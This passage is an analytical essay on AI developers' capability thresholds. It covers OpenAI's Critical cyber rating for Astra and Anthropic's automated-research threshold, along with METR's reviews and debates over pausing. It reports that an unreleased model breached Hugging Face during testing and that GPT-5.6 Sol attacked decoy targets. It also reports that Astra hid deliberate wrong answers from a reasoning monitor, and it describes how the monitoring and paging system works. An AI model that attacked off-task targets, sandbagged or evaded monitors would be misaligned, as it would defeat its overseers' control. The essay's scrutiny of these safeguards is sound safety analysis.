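*GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, takes a more cynical view. It calls the label "an admission and an advertisement at the same time", since no buyer ever turned down a product for being too powerful. The publicity probably did help, but customers also got a model that refuses more security work and sometimes interrupts legitimate tasks, which makes it less appealing.

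### The break-in that came before the rating

The threshold gave less warning than these dates suggest. Before OpenAI raised any doubt about Astra, a different unreleased model had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has rated Critical, so it had not given the other model that rating.

OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI believes they would have prevented the breach. Hugging Face's systems may also have been easier targets than those the definition is meant to cover. Even so, the Critical threshold was too high to cover accidents inside a company, because the framework reserves its strictest development rules for Critical models, and a model without that rating did real damage during development.

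The Hugging Face breach also makes it harder to tell how much the threshold achieved. OpenAI had already begun isolating its research systems because of the breach, and the Astra finding then made the rules stricter. Some measures clearly came from the finding. From 7 August, OpenAI paused Astra activities that didn't meet its new security requirements, and it extended monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. On 18 August, a significant number of the paused activities had not resumed.

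OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation being monitored. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to slower, more capable systems. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page OpenAI's staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's weights and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

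### Stronger refusals and restricted access

For the public release, OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something on its own. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it should. Other AI models wrote the jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the older model was bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. About one attack in twelve (8.5 percent) still got past the model itself, and would have to be stopped by OpenAI's classifiers, which the test left out.

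Restricting access limits misuse at least as much as the refusals do. OpenAI reserves the advanced cyber functions for vetted users through a programme called Daybreak, starting with a small group of testers. The system card reports that Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration exploit with the standard safeguards, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders. Defenders need such demonstrations to learn which flaws are urgent, but an attacker who takes over an approved account gets the same help. OpenAI requires extra account security for this reason, and lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for.

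The evidence on Astra's own conduct is encouraging but harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test involved and placed tempting targets nearby to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those targets in 56 percent of tests run without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 8.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

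Monitoring is meant to catch Astra if it misbehaves, but Astra is better at evading it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra hiding its abilities. Monitors work better when they also have access to a model's actions. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the tempting targets, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack.

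If Astra hid some of its abilities during testing, its Critical rating for cyberattack would still hold, because a model can't fake a working exploit. Hidden abilities are a bigger problem for the ratings that depend on Astra failing tests, such as OpenAI's conclusion that it is below Critical in biology.

### Who decided that the safeguards were enough?

OpenAI's framework allowed it to release Astra, despite the Critical rating, if its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decided that they met this standard. Its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision. The public has only a summary of the report, because the full version could help attackers.

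The framework calls for OpenAI to set a pass mark for each safeguard. The summary gives many scores, but not the refusal rate that would have been too low or the number of successful jailbreaks that would have stopped the release. Readers can see that Astra's safeguards are better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether they are good enough for a model that is also much more dangerous.

OpenAI also reached its verdict quickly, announcing on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient while it was still running a new round of attacks on them. Its searches found more jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. The system card doesn't give dates for these discoveries, so they may have come before the announcement. But announcing a conclusion during the last round of testing makes it harder for that round to change it.

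Outsiders examined parts of the case. Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. The firms could see which safeguard layer had blocked them. OpenAI's own testers found more, possibly because they could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute ran out of time to test Astra acting as an agent, and made no claim about whether the model would escape detection.

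None of these testers gave an overall verdict on the release, and the framework didn't require one. As described so far, the US government's role was also limited. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had also said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

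The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it released much less than the model can do. If it had ignored its threshold, it would have sold the exploit-building functions to everyone. But "sufficiently" has no public meaning apart from OpenAI's decision, so the public has to rely heavily on the company's judgment at the top level of the scale, where the framework describes the possible harm as a catastrophe.

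### What is left of a scale when a model reaches the top?

OpenAI's scale can still sort weaker models. Later in September, the company rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. But Critical is the highest level, so a successor that could break into ten times as many systems as Astra would get the same label.

The framework also makes it fairly easy to carry safeguards over from one model to the next. It covers any release that might reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report", and it expects most releases to need few new safeguards. OpenAI would still test a new frontier model, but there is no higher threshold that would require it to review whether protections built for Astra suit a much stronger model. That now depends entirely on OpenAI's judgement of whether the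 safeguards are sufficient, which is the least public part of the process.

OpenAI could add another level, because existing tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. Astra solved only 38 percent of Irregular's challenges on real products. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that gives no credit for partial progress. A new level might require success against the fully hardened targets that Astra failed to breach, or cap the time and money an attack may take. The current definition includes no such cap, although a model that needs an hour to break into a browser is much more dangerous than one that needs 41 hours.

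### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also took precautions, although its policy never had a formal cyber threshold and version 3.0 dropped cyber operations. In June the company released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

Anthropic therefore ended up doing something similar to OpenAI, which suggests that a company can restrict a dangerous model without a threshold. But without one, it has no public rule requiring it to. If Anthropic decided next year that such restrictions were too burdensome, critics could not point to a cyber threshold in its safety policy, whereas OpenAI would have to explain why a Critical model no longer needed the restrictions.

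Without a shared scale, the companies' ratings are also hard to compare. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* points out that another company released a model of similar strength in the same week and rated it "low". The two ratings may describe different things, since "critical" refers to what a model can do before any safeguards, while "low" often refers to the risk that remains after them. A customer or government that saw only the labels could easily conclude that one model was far more dangerous than the other.

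Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by harm. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm. This covers a model that makes ordinary attacks much more common but never defeats a hardened browser, while OpenAI's Critical level would not. But testers can't observe expected harm in a laboratory, so they have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond. Those estimates are much easier to dispute than whether Astra broke into a browser.

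## What happened to the threshold for automated AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research now depends on how fast AI improves, which, like expected harm, is hard to measure. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 because it feared that models able to do AI research could bring advances faster than it could assess them. The threshold also affects all the others, because if AI starts to improve twice as fast, testers will run out of hard biology and cyber tasks in about half the time, and developers will have half as long to prepare safeguards.

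Anthropic has reworded the threshold four times. On 10 November 2026 it disclosed that it had met the latest version, one day after it judged that its newest released model had not met it.

### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

| Version | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" |
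| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels with separate safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A single, higher threshold, with acceleration measured as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same threshold, with a clearer statement that the doubling refers to AI's overall capabilities |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

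Anthropic originally put two very different abilities into one threshold. A model that can do a junior researcher's job might save a company some salaries, while a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would change the world outside the company. In March 2025, Anthropic sensibly split the threshold into an early level, which called for a written case about misalignment, and a late one.

The early level lasted eleven months. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the junior job, but added that ruling out that ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did much of the work the threshold required without declaring it crossed. Two weeks later, it dropped the early level in version 3.0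 of its policy.

Readers soon noticed that Version 3.0's wording was ambiguous. AI "doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI's capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers were getting twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much harder to satisfy, and said it had always intended it.

The July revision addressed a less obvious case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI because the easy ideas had run out, and that AI's help restored the old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but a chart would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the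 next, and a steady trend may just continue. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The reasoning is fair if the only worry is a runaway. But the excluded case is dangerous in another way, because the company depends on AI for half of its progress and has to trust the AI's work. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage covers some of this danger.

Anthropic also changed the baseline for measuring progress. In February, the baseline was a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. By July, it was the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed significantly, which someone has to identify and defend. Anthropic did the opposite for novel biological weapons, replacing an unstated baseline with a fixed one.

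### What the current definition requires

Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The cost limit excludes models that could do the work only at a prohibitive price.

The other case is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Four things have to be true:

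- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
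- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In the policy's example of this doubling, a developer ordinarily triples both the computation it uses to train its models and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective computation grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one, so effective computation grows 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. In general, if progress runs at *r* times its usual rate, effective computation grows 9^*r* times in a year.

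Most of that increase has to come from better algorithms. If computation still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in that year, which would ordinarily take three years (3 × 3 × 3). The pace of algorithmic progress therefore has to triple for the overall pace to double.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model to estimate how much more productive researchers would have to be to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Researchers need time to think of ideas and computers to test them. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers doesn't change, the pace rises with the square root of researchers' output, so researchers would have to get nine times as much done to triple it.

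If researchers get only twice as much done, algorithmic progress in the same model speeds up by the square root of two, or about 1.4 times. Algorithms then become 4.7 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times, and effective computation grows 14-fold instead of 9-fold. The overall pace of progress rises by about 21 percent, whereas doubling it would mean 81-fold growth. Even if experiments needed no computers, doubling researchers' output would give only 3 × 9 = 27-fold growth.

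Cotra thinks the real requirement may now be nearer to ten times than nine. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. She considers the figure very uncertain, and it depends on labour and experiments mattering equally, which nobody has established. But in any reasonable version of the model, doubling productivity falls well short of doubling progress.

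### Surveys, task tests and trend lines

The threshold is worded precisely, but Anthropic has struggled to find equally precise evidence. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

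METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of substantial acceleration before full automation. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mostly because of evidence that Anthropic hadn't presented. METR's own later tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had done so.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's second Risk Report, notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still considered the threshold unmet, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Because the surveys were unreliable and the tasks too easy, the assessment now rested mainly on estimates of how fast AI was improving.

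Those estimates were very close to the threshold. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

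In terms of the policy's example, 1.97 corresponds to 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No method of measuring AI progress is precise enough to tell these apart. METR was right to suggest that Anthropic should have told the public "roughly two", because a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" will think progress is well below the threshold.

### METR's verdict on the July models

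On 5 November, METR published two documents about Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

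The reasons are in the longer document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR see unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal training metrics, and interview its researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

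METR's main statistical evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa reports that after October 2025 the index rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In the policy's example, a figure of 1.3 would mean 17-fold growth in a year, and a figure of 3 would mean 729-fold growth.

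The comparison period adds to the doubt, because Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was. Under the policy, the baseline should be the fastest sustained progress, so using a slow period would make the threshold seem met too early. However, newer unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, so the rise looks less likely to be a single lucky jump.

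METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase.

That estimate matters because Anthropic's definition requires progress to be double both the earlier rate and the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be double the earlier rate but only about 1.7 times the rate expected without AI. Cotra, who compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's central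 figures fall short of the threshold when compared with the rate expected without AI, but the range of uncertainty easily covers both answers.

Staff impressions can't settle the matter. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra was struck by how well this matched her estimate of tenfold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its criticism of the February survey applies at least as strongly to these polls. People can sincerely feel much faster even while their experiments wait for computers.

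Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That worry is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring about the danger the threshold is meant to address. But the public still has to rely on METR's word, which METR itself considered far from ideal.

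### The filings of November 2026

Anthropic reported its change of mind in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 26 October it submitted Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator. Zinner compared that filing with two later amendments:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
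| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The last two entries can both be right, though they look contradictory. The system card covers only Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic wrote didn't seem close to replacing its research staff. METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, although the model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. In the second amendment, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".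 The definition allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

Basing a warning on an expectation is good practice. Anthropic pointed out that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", since a benchmark score reflects research finished months earlier. But the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of its report. If progress turns out slower than Anthropic expected, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company's forecast was bad or careful but wrong.

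The motive for the disclosure is also unclear. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, which is a strong reason to report the determination promptly. Some investors may also see an AI that speeds up its own improvement as very good news. Either way, Anthropic gave the determination little publicity. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

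Some critics thought the news deserved far more attention. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

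### What the determination obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic plans to keep logs of its development work and search them with AI, improve its search for jailbreaks, and complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and have at least one disinterested outside expert review its Risk Reports on all of this work.

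Anthropic had started on much of this long before November. It had launched the moonshot projects by April and reached its jailbreak goal in October. The threshold may have helped by giving teams something to prepare for. But if a plan is already well advanced when the threshold is reached, reaching it changes little. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications", which suggests that it had not decided beforehand what else should change.

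The outside review could be the most valuable part. When a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must give reviewers an almost complete copy and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers may criticise the company freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the research threshold. In November the company concluded that its overall progress had crossed the threshold, based on models it hadn't finished, but that its newest released model had not. On a literal reading, there may not yet be any "highly capable" model, and the strict rule for outside review would not apply until there is one. Anthropic's general plan for the threshold includes an outside review anyway, so the company would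 look evasive if it relied on the literal reading. It should state that the strict rule applies from the date of a determination, whether or not a particular model has crossed the threshold.

One of Anthropic's stronger, industry-wide recommendations at this threshold is that developers allow for the possibility that AI has manipulated much of the key evidence for their safety claims. By this point, AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind those claims, and may be good at deception. Anthropic's own plan to have AI search the logs would have to account for this possibility. The next Risk Report, due by the middle of February 2027, has to discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the industry-wide recommendations.

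### OpenAI's two levels for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 still has an early and a late threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the early one, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the late one, Critical, if it is the equivalent of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed.

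Anthropic's threshold falls between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. High is based on researchers' productivity, an interpretation Anthropic ruled out for its own threshold in version 3.1. Cotra's model implies that if an assistant doubles what each researcher gets done, overall progress speeds up by only about a fifth. Critical requires progress at five times its 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the fastest earlier pace. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a company could easily meet Anthropic's definition while remaining far below Critical.

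In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High, the lower of its two capability levels, for self-improvement, though it treated the same model as High for cyberattack. High is the more useful level for early warning, but its standard of "a very good assistant" is vague, and whether a model meets it depends on how a company values work that the model does quickly but someone then has to check.

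OpenAI describes the fivefold speed-up as a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, a developer that waits three months to confirm the trend will have produced three more generations of models. The framework's Critical safeguards are supposed to apply during development, so they would start after much of the development they were meant to govern. OpenAI's alternative condition, the superhuman research scientist, could give earlier warning if someone can devise a test for it.

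### Can a trend give warning in time?

A company that measures the pace of progress over the previous twelve months needs time to detect an acceleration. If the pace doubles overnight, the measured pace after six months will be only 1.5 times the old one, because half of the twelve months came before the change. It will reach twice the old pace after a full year, by which time AI will have made two ordinary years of progress. In the policy's example, effective computation would have increased 81-fold by the time the company confirmed that it had crossed the threshold.

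Measuring over six months would halve the delay, but the estimate would be less reliable because it would be based on fewer models. METR had about a year of data on the faster trend, including unpublished scores, and its confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that wanted to be sure of a doubling before acting would have had to wait even longer.

Such a delay is dangerous if the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Cotra reasonably assumes by default that it is, because better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner. A year would then be far too long to wait. The argument against this is that AI hasn't sped up other parts of research. Training runs take time, experiments need computers, and ideas get harder to find. METR's evidence is also strongest for tasks that can be clearly specified and graded, and it is unclear how far the gains carry over to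 choosing which question to study next. These are good reasons to doubt the fastest forecasts, but weak grounds for relying on a threshold that is triggered late.

Anthropic's threshold did give some warning. METR calls it an early warning threshold, and both organisations rated the risk from the July models as low even though those models may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic also declared the threshold met before any released model could replace its staff. It could do this only by using the word "expect", which let it act on forecasts instead of waiting for the trend.

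A test of what a model can do avoids the wait, because a developer can run it as soon as the model exists. Version 3.4 says that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements. Anthropic used to have such a threshold, the entry-level researcher test. It was subjective and hard to run, but an early threshold doesn't have to be exact if meeting it triggers only light requirements, and this one triggered little more than a written argument about the risks. Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that level on 10 February 2026, exactly nine months before it declared the acceleration threshold met.

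## Does crossing a threshold make a developer stop?

When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, its policy did not require it to stop any work. Under its original, stricter policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, but a capability threshold was clearly the reason in only one case.

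### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic used to present its RSP as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund traced how the exception to this promise for other developers' conduct grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", so a competitor that had merely cut corners would not have qualified. Anthropic's example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent that catastrophe.

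The second version, in 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. An ordinary commercial rival could now trigger the exception, so the promise was firm only as long as rivals were about as careful as Anthropic.

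In February 2026, Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause from its policy. Karnofsky called this the biggest change in the new version. He described the old commitments to pause as "implied", though others argue they were stronger. Williams and Freund are unsure whether Anthropic would now pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes regardless of what its rivals do. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic is free to pause but did not commit it to pausing.

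Anthropic also now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections for its models if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. A rival can therefore raise Anthropic's standards, which the old exception only allowed Anthropic to lower when a rival was less careful. But companies reveal little about their security, so Anthropic may rarely have strong evidence that a rival's is better.

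OpenAI's clause on rivals, described earlier, has stricter conditions than Anthropic's old one. OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, so it can't become the least careful developer, but it could still weaken them a lot if the rival is very careless. When Google DeepMind set out security levels for its thresholds in February 2025, it presented them as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

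### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause was a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if they all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company stops while the others continue, a less careful one takes the lead. Anthropic argues that it would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

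The old policy could also have produced a pause that Anthropic had no way to end. Some of the higher safeguards probably need government help, and Anthropic noted that US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company could have defined these safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic also argued that the prospect of a pause tempts a company to conclude that its model is just below the threshold. When tests are as ambiguous as those in biology, a company could do so without lying.

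The strength of the first argument depends on guesses that nobody can check. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposed, for illustration, that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does so instead. With those odds, stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

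This leaves out the possibility that a pause persuades others to slow down. Suppose that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, and that a lone pause leads to one with probability *q*. Pausing is the better choice if

0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

which means that *q* has to be above about 57 percent. Few people would put it that high. But the calculation also assumes that pausing means losing the lead entirely. If a short pause costs only a tenth as much, so that the chance of a good outcome falls from 80 to 78 percent when nobody follows, *q* has to be only about 12 percent. A short pause is less likely to impress anyone, so *q* would be lower too, but the argument is clearly much stronger against an open-ended pause than against one of a few weeks.

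### Marginal risk as a reason to go ahead

A company that doesn't want to stop can also point to its model's marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to that already posed by what exists, including rivals' models. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one model protects few people. Anthropic must assess both marginal and overall risk in its Risk Reports. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

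Marginal-risk reasoning can be correct for every company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models, and the chance that someone uses one of them to cause a catastrophe is 5 percent a year. If one developer withdraws, most attackers switch to the other four, and the chance falls only to 4.9 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds 0.1 percentage points. Those contributions add up to only 0.5 points, so the other 4.5 are missing from the developers' accounts of their marginal risk. This is why it matters that Anthropic must also report the overall risk.

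Marginal risk is also a much worse excuse when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. If a company's model breaks into a hospital's computers during training, the harm to the hospital is no smaller just because a rival's model might have done the same.

### Replies from those who wanted a pause

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but point out that a pause could have helped solve it. If a company gives up revenue because it thinks its model is too dangerous, governments and rivals will probably take that seriously. The company won't get the same reaction if it concludes in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it did in early 2026. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation didn't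 look likely.

People who had relied on the promise have a different complaint. Competition was no surprise in 2026, since METR and Karnofsky had discussed it when they proposed if-then commitments, and Anthropic had written its exceptions with it in mind. Anyone who took a job at the company because it would pause had reason to think it had already considered the risk of falling behind. Governments had since done less than Anthropic hoped, which is a fair reason to revise a plan but a weak one for breaking a promise that others had acted on. Williams and Freund note that such people may now doubt Anthropic's new commitments as well. This doubt could also hinder collective action, because rivals are unlikely to match a promise they expect Anthropic to withdraw.

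Some of the best evidence against the argument comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to copy them, but he concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right on both points, a company that fell six months behind would still have plenty of safety research to do and would keep some of its influence over rivals.

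Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by staying in front, encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The pause would buy time and show China that the US is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the lead to China. But Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so the pause would achieve little without an agreement.

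Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and no outsider could tell when the condition had been met.

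### What stopped in 2026

The table lists the main stoppages. A few of OpenAI's overlapped.

| When | What stopped | What set it off | What lets or let it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Incident | Checks on each job under tighter isolation |
| Two weeks after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | Incident | Better-defended research systems and wider monitoring |
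| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Threshold | Meeting the rules, one activity at a time |
| Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and threshold | Evidence from smaller runs that models behave well |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | Incident | Tighter security and no internet access in frontier training |
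| November to January, at least | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Leaders' judgement | Better security and alignment, as Anthropic judges them |
| Announced 30 November | General release of new advanced Anthropic models | Leaders' judgement | Safeguards that keep pace with development, as Anthropic judges them |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

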